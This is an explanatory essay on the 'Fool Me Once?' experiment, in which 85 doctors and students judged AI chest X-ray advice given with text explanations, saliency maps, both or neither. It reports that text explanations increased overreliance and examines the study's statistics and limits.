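# How text explanations and saliency maps affect clinicians' reliance on AI advice: the "Fool Me Once?" chest X-ray study

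## What the study tested and how

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students checked an AI's suggestions about chest X-rays. They accepted wrong suggestions more often when the AI explained them with a sentence of text than when it marked the image with a heatmap or gave both. On average, participants ranked text alone as their favourite kind of explanation.

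The experiment simulated clinical decision support, in which software makes a recommendation about a patient and a clinician decides whether to follow it. In this study, the AI advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, that the software reported as present in the X-ray. Clinicians lose accuracy when they reject correct advice or accept incorrect advice, and researchers call the latter overreliance.

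Explanations should help with both errors. If the software gives a reason for suggesting pneumonia, a doctor can compare it with the image and, ideally, spot when the software is wrong. To test this, Kayser and colleagues counted an explanation as useful if it raised human accuracy, the share of cases in which a participant correctly accepts or rejects the advice. Hase and colleagues had shown in 2020 that users' preferences among explanations do not track how well those users can predict a model's behaviour, although preferences would have been easier to measure.

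Kayser and colleagues preregistered the study, publicly recording their research questions and planned analysis in advance. They presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. Kayser (2025) gives a fuller account of the experiment in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*.

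### Heatmaps and sentences

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which regions most influenced the AI's output. The study made its maps with a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, the image classifiers that pass a picture through many layers of small learned filters. The last of these layers puts out a stack of "feature maps". Each one is a coarse grid whose cells record how strongly some learned pattern shows up in that part of the picture. The network in this study has 1,024 such maps of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM turns them into one heatmap as follows:

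1. Choose a finding $c$, say pneumonia, and take the network's raw score for it, $y^c$.
2. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$, compute the gradient, i.e. how much the pneumonia score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map (49 here). This gives one weight per map, which approximates how much that pattern matters for pneumonia:

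$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set every negative cell to zero (the "ReLU" operation):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Stretch the resulting small grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it in.

Step 4 drops the negative cells because they probably belong to some other finding. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than just the target object.

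A Grad-CAM map is blurry because only 49 cells cover the whole chest. It also shows only location, so a doctor who sees a bright patch beside the heart can't tell from the map whether the cloudiness of the lung or the outline of the heart influenced the score. Kayser and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because it is widely used and because Saporta and colleagues (2022) had found it the most accurate of the common saliency methods at locating disease on chest X-rays.

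A text explanation, which the paper calls a "natural language explanation" (NLE), is a sentence in which the AI gives a reason for its suggestion. A model needs examples of reasons to generate one, and radiology reports contain many because radiologists routinely write down the evidence for what they suspect. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) searched a public collection of 227,827 reports for phrases like "compatible with" and "worrisome for", then applied rules to identify which finding was the evidence and which the conclusion. The resulting dataset, MIMIC-NLE, contains 38,003 pairs of image and explanation. *WeNLEX* (2026), a more recent paper on generating such sentences, still describes MIMIC-NLE as the only dataset of its kind for chest X-ray classification that its authors know of.

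The 2024 paper names MIMIC-NLE as the training data, while Kayser's thesis specifies a revised version with 54,378 explanations. The thesis is surely right, because the study's AI suggested findings (aspiration, alveolar haemorrhage) that the original version has no labels for. The revision also affects the content of the AI's explanations. Many radiologists' explanations compare the image with an earlier scan, and a model trained on them will describe made-up changes since a scan it never had, so Kayser removed every such sentence.

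The model also learned the radiologists' habit of hedging. In one case, the explanation for the advice "pneumonia" was "Right lower lobe opacity is likely atelectasis, but pneumonia is a possibility." (An opacity is a whitish area on the film, and atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung.) Such wording is normal in a radiology report but odd as support for a pneumonia diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues treated assertiveness as part of a text explanation and did not vary it separately.

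### Correct, faithful, plausible

People can mean at least three different things when they call an explanation good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to humans) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output). Kayser and colleagues add explanation correctness, or how far an explanation's content is clinically true.

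Kayser's thesis gives an example of how an explanation's correctness can differ from its faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia and explains it by an opacity in the right lower lung. If the model did respond to what it registered as a right-sided opacity, but the opacity is on the left, the explanation is faithful but false. It is true but unfaithful if the opacity is on the right and the model internally placed it on the left, and a tired doctor might be convinced in either case.

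The study used radiologists' ratings to measure the explanations' correctness, but did not measure their faithfulness. There is little reason to assume the text explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use almost exactly this set-up, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, as their example of a system whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The generator in this study receives the predicted finding and then writes a reason for it, so the prediction does not depend on the sentence. Kayser counters that training ties the two together somewhat, because it also adjusts the image classifier in response to errors in the sentences, but this link is loose.

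Better decisions by the participants could not have shown that an explanation was faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random sensible words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do very well but learn nothing about how it reasons. Testing faithfulness directly is still hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls it an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process and the available proxy tests rely on different assumptions.

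### One classifier under four names

Participants saw the AI advice under four conditions: with no explanation, with a saliency map, with a text explanation, or with a map and text combined. Each condition appeared to use a different AI model, with its own name and colour scheme, but the same classifier, a standard convolutional network called DenseNet-121, produced the advice in all four. Kayser and colleagues did this so that a participant who came to distrust the saliency maps, for example, would not carry that distrust into the next condition.

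The DenseNet reduces an X-ray to the 7 by 7 grid described above, with 1,024 numbers per cell. It averages these numbers over the grid to compute a score for each finding. A text decoder, which is a small language model, uses the unaveraged numbers and the name of the predicted finding to write the explanation.

The model reached a weighted AUC of 0.75. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding than to a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The weighted AUC is an average across findings that gives common findings more weight. An AUC of 0.75 is mediocre, but this was acceptable because the researchers wanted to study imperfect AI with imperfect explanations. They turned the model's scores into advice by setting a cut-off for each finding that balanced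 missed cases against false alarms. They then drew cases at random from those above the cut-off.

### An hour in the study

Applicants first filled in a screening form with a quiz on three chest X-rays, set at the level of the British medical-student curriculum. For each image, they marked whether it showed pneumonia, fluid around the lung, or a collapsed lobe, and where. A fully correct answer for an image earned four points, and marking a finding on the wrong side of the chest lost the applicant one point. Kayser turned away anyone who scored below 8 out of 12.

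Participants worked online for about an hour. They answered a survey about their experience with AI, watched a three-minute instruction video, and then went through four blocks of 20 cases, one block per condition, in an order randomised for each person. Between blocks, the software enforced a three-minute break and offered a guided meditation. Participants gave their opinions of each "model" in a closing survey.

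For each case, participants saw the X-ray, a line of patient context (approximate age, sex and the reason for the scan), the AI advice and, except in the control condition, an explanation. They then said whether the suggested finding was "Not present", "Maybe present" or "Definitely present". "Maybe" meant that the evidence was inconclusive but worth mentioning in the radiology report, and it counted as accepting the advice. When there was an explanation, participants also rated from 1 to 7 how useful it had been in deciding whether the AI was right, partly to encourage them to look at it.

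In one case, the AI's advice was alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung). The text explanation described opacities near the centre of both lungs, worse on the right, that "could be due to asymmetric edema, infection, aspiration, or hemorrhage". The reference radiologists judged that there was no haemorrhage, but they rated the explanations for this case highly because what the AI described was relevant to its incorrect diagnosis. Participants did worse on this X-ray with an explanation than without one.

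Participants received a £30 voucher, or £60 if they performed in the top fifth. The researchers added the bonus because participants in pilot sessions increasingly agreed with the AI over the hour, and interviews afterwards suggested fatigue and fading motivation as the causes. Kayser reports that this increase in agreement did not recur in the main study.

Some of the other design choices look strange until one knows the reasons for them:

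- **No diagnosis before the advice.** Participants saw the AI advice at once and never had to commit to a reading of their own. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had found that this order makes people rely on the AI more, and Kayser wanted as much engagement with the advice and its explanations as possible.
- **An AI that is right 70% of the time.** A deployed product should do better. But a study of overreliance needs wrong advice, and a very accurate AI supplies so little of it that the researchers would have needed far more participants. After trying 60, 70 and 80% in pilots, Kayser settled on 70% as the best trade-off between realism and budget. The danger was that participants would write the AI off altogether. Kayser thought non-specialists less likely to notice its error rate, and points out that they did go on to overrely on it.
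- **One finding per X-ray.** Real images often show several. With a full list, though, the explanations for different findings could have contradicted each other, and participants would have noticed what the AI had missed. As it was, the AI only ever claimed that something was present, so every piece of wrong advice was a false alarm.

### From 160 cases to 80

Kayser and colleagues had three experienced radiologists annotate 160 cases under the same conditions as the participants and with the same three answer options. The radiologists' majority vote determined whether the AI's advice was correct. The X-rays already came with radiology reports, but many of the patients were in intensive care, where reports may leave out routine findings, so a finding missing from a report could still be present on the X-ray. The radiologists who wrote the reports could also consult earlier scans, which the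 participants could not.

The radiologists also rated the correctness of the saliency map, the text explanation and the two together on a scale from 1 to 7. When they thought the advice was wrong, they instead rated how correctly the explanation highlighted findings that would be relevant to that advice. The explanation's correctness score was the average of the three ratings.

Kayser then dropped 16 cases in which one radiologist had answered "Not present" and another "Definitely present". The final 80 cases came from the rest, 56 with right advice and 24 with wrong. They were picked so that each finding had a similar share of errors and the correctness scores were spread as evenly as possible from bad to good. Even in this set, the radiologists agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.45 and 0.50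 for each pair of them. Chest X-rays are hard to read, so the answer key is somewhat uncertain too.

Every participant judged all 80 images once. The images rotated across conditions, so one participant might see an X-ray with a heatmap while another saw it with text, and each image appeared equally often in every condition. The AI's advice was correct for 70% of the images in each block, or 14 out of 20.

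### The participants

Kayser and colleagues wanted participants who could read a chest X-ray but might still want help. Because Gaube and colleagues (2021) had found that people with more radiology expertise dismiss AI suggestions more readily, the team excluded practising radiologists but accepted radiologists in training. Simulations based on the pilots suggested that about 80 participants would be enough to detect the expected effects. The team recruited through mailing lists and personal networks, mainly in the United Kingdom and Romania. Of the 223 people who completed the screening form, 85 took part.

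According to the thesis, 38.7% of participants were radiology residents, 22.7% were medical students in their fifth or sixth year, and 20.0% were residents in other specialties. Another 9.3% were in the general training that follows medical school, 5.3% were students in their first four years, and 4.0% were consultants outside radiology. The country where participants had mostly studied or practised was Romania for 48.8%, the UK for 29.3%, Germany for 6.1%, India and Nigeria for 3.7% each, and Turkey for 1.2%. Some participants' details are presumably missing, because the training percentages give whole numbers of people for a total of 75 and the country percentages for a total of 82, not for all 85.

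## How each kind of explanation changed accuracy

Averaged over all cases, the explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants judged the AI advice correctly 67.0% of the time without an explanation and 65.4% to 66.3% of the time with one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. They would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, because the AI was right 70% of the time. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues looked at wrong and right advice separately:

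| Condition | All cases | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.0% | about 53% | 73.8% |
| Saliency map | 65.4% | about 53% | 71.4% |
| Text explanation | 65.5% | 46.4% | 74.5% |
| Combined explanation | 66.3% | 53.7% | 72.3% |

These percentages are predictions from a statistical model fitted to the participants' answers. Simple tests on raw averages assume that every answer is independent, but here the same 85 people judged the same 80 images, and some people read X-rays better than others, just as some images are harder. The model therefore gives each participant $i$ and each image $j$ an adjustment of its own:

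$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = F_{ij} + u_i + u_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the participant judges the image correctly, $u_i$ reflects the participant's skill, and $u_j$ reflects the image's difficulty. $F_{ij}$ contains the factors the researchers studied: whether the advice was right, which explanation came with it, how correct that explanation was, and how these factors interact.

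When participants saw only text explanations, they caught fewer than half of the AI's errors. Their accuracy on wrong advice was 7.3 percentage points lower than with combined explanations and 6.2 points lower than with saliency maps. Both differences were significant at p < .05, meaning that differences at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the kinds of explanation had the same effect. The difference between text and no explanation was about as large but reached only p < .1. The evidence that text does worse than no explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence that it does worse than saliency maps.

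Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a text explanation, against an average of 63.8% otherwise. Some of this extra agreement was with right advice, where accuracy was highest with text, though the differences there were not significant. Participants were also somewhat worse at telling right from wrong advice when they had only text. By our calculation from the table, they accepted right advice 21 points more often than wrong advice with text (74.5% against 53.6%), compared with about 24 points with saliency maps, 26 with combined explanations and 27 with no explanation.

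### Gains on right advice, losses on wrong advice

How the extra agreement affects overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. We calculated an example from the accuracies above, assuming that clinicians judge 1,000 cases and the AI is right in 700 of them. Compared with combined explanations, text explanations would raise accuracy by 2.2 points on the 700 right suggestions, or about 15 more correct decisions, and lower it by 7.3 points on the 300 wrong ones, or about 22 fewer. The net loss would be about 7 correct decisions per 1,000 cases.

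A more accurate AI would give text more chances to gain and fewer to lose. If the rates carried over, the two kinds of explanation would break even at the AI accuracy $a$ for which

$$2.2\,a = 7.3\,(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{7.3}{9.5} \approx 0.77$$

Above 77%, text alone would produce more correct decisions. However, the 2.2-point advantage was not significant and may well be zero, in which case text alone would never produce more correct decisions. Clinicians might also accept more advice from a better AI whatever explanation it gave, which would change both rates.

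The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Wrong advice in this study was always a false alarm, so participants who accepted it let a false alarm through, while those who rejected right advice missed a real finding. Text produced more false alarms and (if the 2.2 points are real) fewer misses. At 70% AI accuracy, anyone who considers a miss more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm (21.9 divided by 15.4, the unrounded figures) would prefer text to the combination. Human accuracy alone therefore can't show which explanation is safest for patients, though overreliance can still harm them.

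### When the explanation is better or worse than the advice

An AI can give a false reason for a correct suggestion, or describe an image accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. To study these combinations, Kayser and colleagues split the explanations of each type into a more correct half and a less correct half, using the radiologists' ratings. Together with the correctness of the advice, this gives four cases, and the paper illustrates each with an X-ray from the study:

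- **Revealing** (wrong advice, less correct explanation). The AI wrongly suggested atelectasis because "streaky opacities in the lung bases likely reflect atelectasis". The radiologists rated the explanations poorly, and participants who saw them caught the error more often than those who saw only the advice.
- **Confusing** (right advice, less correct explanation). The AI correctly suggested aspiration, which means that food or fluid has got into the lungs. But its text named atelectasis as the possible cause of the opacities and mentioned aspiration only as something else to consider. Participants did worse with an explanation than without.
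- **Misleading** (wrong advice, more correct explanation). This is the suggestion of alveolar haemorrhage described earlier, where the AI described relevant opacities but there was no haemorrhage.
- **Convincing** (right advice, more correct explanation). The AI correctly suggested pneumonia and gave the hedged sentence quoted earlier, according to which the opacity was "likely atelectasis". Participants did very well on this image, especially with text.

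The sentences for aspiration and pneumonia have almost the same structure, since both put atelectasis first. But the radiologists rated one low and the other high, so hedged wording alone can't explain the ratings.

The next table shows human accuracy in all four cases. Its last two rows group the cases by whether the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues call matching explanations "insightful" and the others "deceptive".

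| Case | No explanation | Saliency map | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Misleading | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Confusing | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Convincing | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Matching (revealing and convincing) | 70.2% | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Not matching (misleading and confusing) | 63.9% | 59.0% | 62.4% | 60.0% |

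Participants were least accurate with misleading text explanations, judging 40.9% of these cases correctly, against 51.0% without an explanation (p < .05, though the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests). Misleading explanations tend to describe things that a doctor can see on the X-ray but that aren't evidence for the suggested diagnosis. A doctor who checks the description against the image will see that it is accurate, and may then accept the diagnosis too.

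The same readiness to accept text helped participants when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, because poor text led them to reject the advice less often than poor saliency maps did. In these confusing cases, their accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with saliency maps and 5.7 points higher than with combined explanations (both p < .05).

Kayser warns that the halves reflect relative correctness, so a "more correct" explanation may still contain errors. Cases without an explanation have no rating, so the researchers sorted each of those images by the average rating of its three explanations. The table's first column therefore covers a somewhat different set of images from the text column, and the 10.1-point gap for misleading text reflects both the effect of the text and any difference between the two sets.

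### How a poor heatmap can help

When the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw a poor heatmap were right 59.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% for those who saw a poor text explanation. This is probably because errors in a heatmap are easy to see. One participant said the heatmap was less trustworthy because it often focused outside the lungs even though the AI was suggesting a lung problem. That distrust was useful when the AI was wrong. A sentence about streaky opacities in the lung bases is harder to dismiss, because the doctor has to look for faint streaks and decide whether they are there.

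Participants' ratings of usefulness support this account. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. Their ratings of text and combined explanations showed no such pattern.

The fitted model also suggests that participants noticed the quality of saliency maps more than the quality of text. "Fool Me Once?" reports a coefficient for how much the effect of explanation correctness on the odds of a correct answer differed between right and wrong advice. The coefficient should be positive, because a better explanation should encourage people to accept the advice, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. It was 0.61 for combined explanations (p = .002) and 0.46 for saliency maps (p = .014). For text it was 0.18 (p = .27), which is compatible with no difference.

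### Why the combination gave no overall gain

Participants were most accurate with combined explanations when the explanations' correctness matched that of the advice. They then judged 76.5% of cases correctly, compared with 70.2% without an explanation, 72.0% with saliency maps and 69.4% with text. All three differences were significant, and the benefit of the combination remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Kayser suggests that participants could use both sources of information to work out whether the AI was right. In the closing survey, however, some participants said they found it confusing when the heatmap and the text had a different focus, such as opposite sides of the chest. But such a disagreement is also a warning that something is wrong, which clinicians could not get from either explanation alone.

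The advantage disappeared when the explanation and the AI advice did not match in correctness. In those cases, accuracy with combined explanations was 60.0%, 3.9 points lower than with no explanation (p = .06), and accuracy with saliency maps was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation (p < .05). Across all cases, these losses cancelled the gains, so accuracy was 66.3% with combined explanations and 67.0% with no explanation.

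Kayser and colleagues recommend combining text and heatmaps "when aligned", but clinicians can't apply this recommendation case by case, because they would already need to know whether the AI's advice is correct to judge whether the explanation matches it in correctness. The result is more useful to developers, who can have experts rate a sample of outputs, as the researchers did here, and see how often good explanations accompany wrong advice before deciding what to show.

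The paper and the thesis both contain two slips about this result. A figure caption attributes the 76.5% to text alone, although the bar shows combined explanations. One sentence also gives the gain over no explanation as 4.3 points, but the figure and a later passage give 6.3. The larger number is probably the intended one, since the reported gains over text (7.1 points) and saliency maps (4.5 points) also fit 76.5%. As a rough check, we averaged the revealing and convincing results for combined explanations, weighting them 30 to 70 to match the AI's ratio of wrong to right advice. This gives about 75%, or a gain of about 5 points over no explanation.

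### What participants preferred

Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to these results. When they ranked the four "models" at the end, text explanations had the best average rank (1.85, where 1 is best), followed by combined explanations (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and saliency maps (3.11). Slightly more participants ranked the combination first (40.0%, against 38.9% for text), but more also ranked it last (about 9%, against about 2%). Text also scored highest on all five qualities in the survey, which included trust, ease of understanding and whether participants felt they had learned something.

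On average, participants also judged the saliency-map model to be 17% less accurate than the text model, although both gave advice from the same classifier and were right equally often. Kayser and colleagues think participants overrelied on the text model because they overestimated its accuracy. This is plausible, but participants gave their estimates after the task, so they may have thought the text model more accurate because they had agreed with it more often. They also underestimated the models' accuracy overall, so any overestimate of the text model was relative to the others.

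Participants' ratings during the task show the same preference. On the 7-point scale, average usefulness was 3.81 for text, 3.58 for combined explanations and 3.06 for saliency maps, all below the midpoint of 4. Participants found text more useful when they agreed with the AI (4.11) than when they disagreed (3.17), a significantly larger difference than for saliency maps. An explanation is a weak safeguard if people find it useful mainly when they agree with the AI. Still, participants rated every kind of explanation higher in cases they judged correctly.

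Participants also took longer when they were given explanations. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a case without an explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, excluding the 5.1% of cases that took more than two minutes. Adding a saliency map to text therefore added little time, but compared with no explanation, the combination took 20% longer and did not improve overall accuracy. One participant liked the text because "I could rapidly decide whether I agreed", although participants took longer on average with text than with a saliency map or no explanation. Whether an explanation was correct had no significant effect on how long they took.

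### Possible causes

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may rely too much on text because it sounds assertive or human. They cite Calisto and colleagues (2023) on assertive AI suggestions in medical imaging and Breum and colleagues (2024) on the persuasive power of language models. The experiment did not test either reason, because the researchers did not vary how assertive or human the text sounded.

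The assertiveness explanation also doesn't fit well with the text participants saw. Many of the sentences were full of "may", "could" and "likely", and one participant praised them for highlighting uncertainty. Hedging might even have increased acceptance, since "Maybe present" counted as accepting the advice and is a natural response to a sentence containing "could be". If so, we would expect text to produce a larger share of "maybe" answers among the acceptances. But participants chose "Definitely present" in about a third of acceptances under every condition, with no significant differences. The model for these answers fitted poorly, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that hedging increased acceptance.

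The results for misleading text suggest another possible cause, which is that people accept a conclusion because the observations offered to support it are true. If so, an explanation would not need an assertive tone or a human-sounding voice to mislead doctors, and a list of the same observations should mislead them about as much as a sentence does.

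## How strong the evidence is and where it stops

The finding that text explanations increase overreliance comes from answers to 24 X-rays with wrong advice. In full, the mixed-effects logistic regression behind the accuracies above is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_j + \beta_{2,t} + \beta_{3,t}A_j + \beta_{4,t}Q_{jt} + \beta_{5,t}Q_{jt}A_j + u_i + u_j$$

Here $A_j$ is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, $t$ is the kind of explanation, and $Q_{jt}$ is the radiologists' correctness rating of the explanation minus the average rating for its kind. The coefficients $\beta_{2,t}$ and $\beta_{3,t}$ let each kind of explanation affect accuracy differently on wrong and right advice, and $\beta_{4,t}$ and $\beta_{5,t}$ let the effect of the explanation's correctness differ in the same way. All four are zero when there is no explanation. The adjustments for participant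 and image, $u_i$ and $u_j$, are "random intercepts", meaning they are the same in every condition.

Kayser and colleagues gave correctness a separate coefficient for each kind of explanation because a correctness rating of 5 means something different for a saliency map than for a sentence, which makes more specific claims that can be right or wrong. These coefficients are hard to interpret individually. For text, for example, $\beta_{2,t}$ only describes wrong advice given with a sentence of average correctness. The researchers therefore used the fitted model to predict accuracy in each condition and tested the differences between predictions.

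### The joint test

They first compared this model with a baseline that contained only advice correctness and the two random intercepts. The full model fitted significantly better ($\chi^2 = 28.21$ on 12 degrees of freedom, $p = .005$). The 12 degrees of freedom correspond to four sets of three explanation coefficients. Explanations were therefore related to accuracy in some way, but this test can't identify which kind of explanation mattered. Half of the added coefficients concern explanation correctness, so the result could in principle come entirely from participants reacting to good and bad saliency maps.

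The improvement is also small. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a measure of fit with a penalty of 2 points per coefficient, fell only from 5504.3 to 5500.1 (lower is better). The stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets the penalty per coefficient at the logarithm of the number of observations, which is more than 8 points here, so the baseline's BIC would be more than 70 points lower. Kayser and colleagues say both criteria guided their choice of model but report only the AIC for this comparison. They still had good reason to keep the terms their experiment was designed to test.

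The two criteria also reveal a puzzle about the data. If 85 participants judge 80 images each, they make 6,800 decisions. But Kayser's thesis gives an AIC of 6499.1 and a BIC of 6604.9 for the fitted model, and the gap between them depends only on the number of parameters $k$ (16 here) and of observations $n$:

$$\mathrm{BIC} - \mathrm{AIC} = k(\ln n - 2)$$

This gives about 5,500 decisions. The AIC in the paper is 1,000 points lower for what should be the same model, so the paper's fit probably used even fewer decisions. Neither text explains the difference. Both report the same accuracies, so it is unclear which fit produced them.

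### What survives correction

"Fool Me Once?" compared all six pairs of its four conditions overall, then separately for right and wrong advice, and then separately for the revealing, misleading, confusing and convincing cases. That makes 42 comparisons. If explanations had no effect, about two of them would still reach p < .05 by chance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the highest rank $k$ for which

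$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. The aim is to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%.

Both texts include a figure with corrected results. After correction, the advantage of combined explanations whose correctness matches that of the advice remains significant over text and over no explanation (both p < .01), but weakens to p < .1 over saliency maps. No difference within any of the four cases stays below .05. This includes the harm from misleading text and the advantage of poor saliency maps over poor text in helping clinicians spot wrong advice. The benefits of text in confusing cases weaken to p < .1.

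The surviving result also has a weakness. Kayser's thesis lists the planned tests for the four cases separately, so the decision to pool the revealing and convincing cases may have come later.

The corrected figure omits the overall comparisons for wrong advice, which are the main evidence for overreliance on text explanations. In the uncorrected results, text differed significantly from saliency maps and from combined explanations, with both p-values between .01 and .05. If the correction covers only the six comparisons for wrong advice, these differences remain significant only if both p-values are at most .0167. If it also covers the six for right advice, neither difference can remain significant.

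A rough calculation suggests they would fail either way. Each condition had up to 510 answers to wrong advice (85 participants with six wrong suggestions each). Treating these answers as independent gives a standard error of about 3.1 points for the difference between two conditions. The 7.3-point gap between text and combined explanations then has a p-value of about .02 and a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13 points. The 6.2-point gap between text and saliency maps has a p-value of about .05 and an interval from about 0 to 12 points.

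Kayser and colleagues defend their results by citing the preregistration, the small number of tests and their emphasis on effect sizes. Preregistration does help, because the thesis treats accuracy as the main outcome and says the preregistration listed usefulness ratings, decision times and certainty as exploratory, so the researchers did not search many outcomes for one that worked. But 42 comparisons are not few, and planning them in advance does not reduce the number of chances for a false positive. The effect sizes are also inconclusive, because the plausible effects range from negligible to very large.

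The pattern of the results is a better argument. When the advice was wrong, accuracy in the other three conditions differed by only about one percentage point, and text was the clear outlier. Comparing text with the average of the other three gives p ≈ .008 by the same rough method, but one would only choose this test after seeing the results.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that participants noticed the quality of saliency maps more than the quality of text. The coefficients are 0.46 for saliency maps and 0.18 for text. The difference of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.24, so it is far from statistically significant.

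### Twenty-four images and 24 sentences

Each X-ray had only one text explanation, so the results for wrong advice with text explanations come from just 24 sentences. Recruiting more doctors would give a more precise estimate of how they respond to these sentences, but it would not show whether other sentences would mislead them as much.

The regression does not fully account for this. Its random intercepts let some images be harder than others, but it has no random slopes, which would let the effect of text vary by image. A sentence about a plausible opacity might mislead many doctors, while a clumsy one might not mislead any. Without random slopes, the model treats 21 answers to the same persuasive sentence as 21 separate pieces of evidence about text in general.

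Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated what happens when researchers leave out slopes of this kind. The simulated experiments had 24 sampled units, like the 24 images here. In the design closest to this study's, tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 17% of the time with four observations per unit and condition, and 40% with sixteen. Including the slope reduced the rate to about 6%. These rates don't apply directly to this study, because Barr simulated continuous outcomes with effects that varied a lot between units.

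How much the omission matters depends on how much the effect of text varied between images, which neither the paper nor the thesis reports. If the gap between text and combined explanations varied between images with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would rise from about 3.1 to 3.7 points. The 7.3-point gap would then be only borderline significant (p ≈ .05), even before correction.

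Researchers often leave out random slopes, but they disagree about this choice. The eye-movement paper *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* points out that including every possible slope can greatly reduce statistical power when the effects vary little. The accented-speech paper *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* describes two competing approaches, including as many slopes as possible and adding only those that improve the model. For this study, it would be enough to report whether the result holds with a slope for images.

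The misleading cases involve even fewer images. Accuracy with text was 40.9% on misleading advice, 50.0% on revealing advice and 46.4% on all wrong advice, which implies that about 40% of the wrong suggestions, or roughly ten images, had misleading text. The researchers separately divided each kind of explanation into a more correct and a less correct half, so an image could be in the more correct half for its text and the less correct half for its saliency map. Comparisons between kinds of explanation on misleading cases therefore partly compare different X-rays.

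That is a problem because the images varied so much in difficulty. According to the paper's model, a participant who is 67% accurate on an average image would be about 54% accurate on an image one standard deviation harder and 78% accurate on one a standard deviation easier. If two groups of twelve images had only half their images in common, chance differences in difficulty would typically shift the accuracy gap between them by about 4 points either way. The image intercepts can correct for some of this, but the 10.1-point effect of misleading text is still much less certain than its size suggests.

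### An uncertain answer key

The radiologists' moderate agreement (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50) implies that they split two to one on roughly a third of the 80 images. When two of them answered "Not present" and the third "Maybe present", the study counted the advice as wrong, along with any participant who also answered "Maybe present". Some of the answers it measured as overreliance therefore matched one of the three radiologists' readings. Kayser notes that laboratory tests, such as a sputum analysis confirming pneumonia, would in theory give a better standard, but no public dataset includes them.

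Errors in the answer key can't easily explain why text explanations did worse than the other conditions, since all four used the same images and key. Such errors matter more for the absolute numbers, such as the 53.6% of wrong suggestions that participants accepted with text explanations. The ratings of explanation correctness may be even less reliable than the key, because they require a finer judgement, and Kayser and colleagues report no measure of agreement for them.

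### What the pilots predicted

Kayser chose the number of participants by simulating the experiment 3,000 times under assumed accuracies and counting how often the tests found an effect. The assumptions came from pilot studies and related work. In the pilots, participants judged 34% of wrong suggestions correctly with saliency maps, 34% with text and 28% with both. Without an explanation, they judged 13% correctly, which Kayser thought was unrealistically low. The simulations therefore also included a scenario with weaker effects, in which accuracy on wrong advice was 40% without an explanation, 48% with saliency maps or text, and 45% with both.

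Every scenario in the power analysis assumed that text and saliency maps would do equally well on wrong advice and that the combination would do slightly worse. In the main study, text did worst and the combination did best. The power analysis therefore doesn't show how likely the study was to detect the difference it reported. Power also depends on the number of stimuli as well as participants, as Pargent, Koch and colleagues stress in *A Tutorial on Tailored Simulation-Based Sample Size Planning for Experimental Designs*, a later version of the guide the team followed. Kayser's simulations varied the number of participants and the share of wrong advice, but the number of images stayed small.

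The mismatch with the pilots counts in the study's favour in one way, since the researchers clearly did not design the experiment to make text look bad. But it also means no earlier data supported the result, and the true effect may be smaller than reported. If the real difference were 5 points, the result of a study with a standard error of 3.1 points would be statistically significant only about 36% of the time, and only when chance had inflated the estimate to at least 6 points.

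### From the experiment to the clinic

Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't fully reproduce clinical work and that they did not follow participants over time. They add that volunteers may differ from non-volunteers and that the group does not represent clinicians worldwide. The design has several other limits, some of which the researchers discuss only as design choices.

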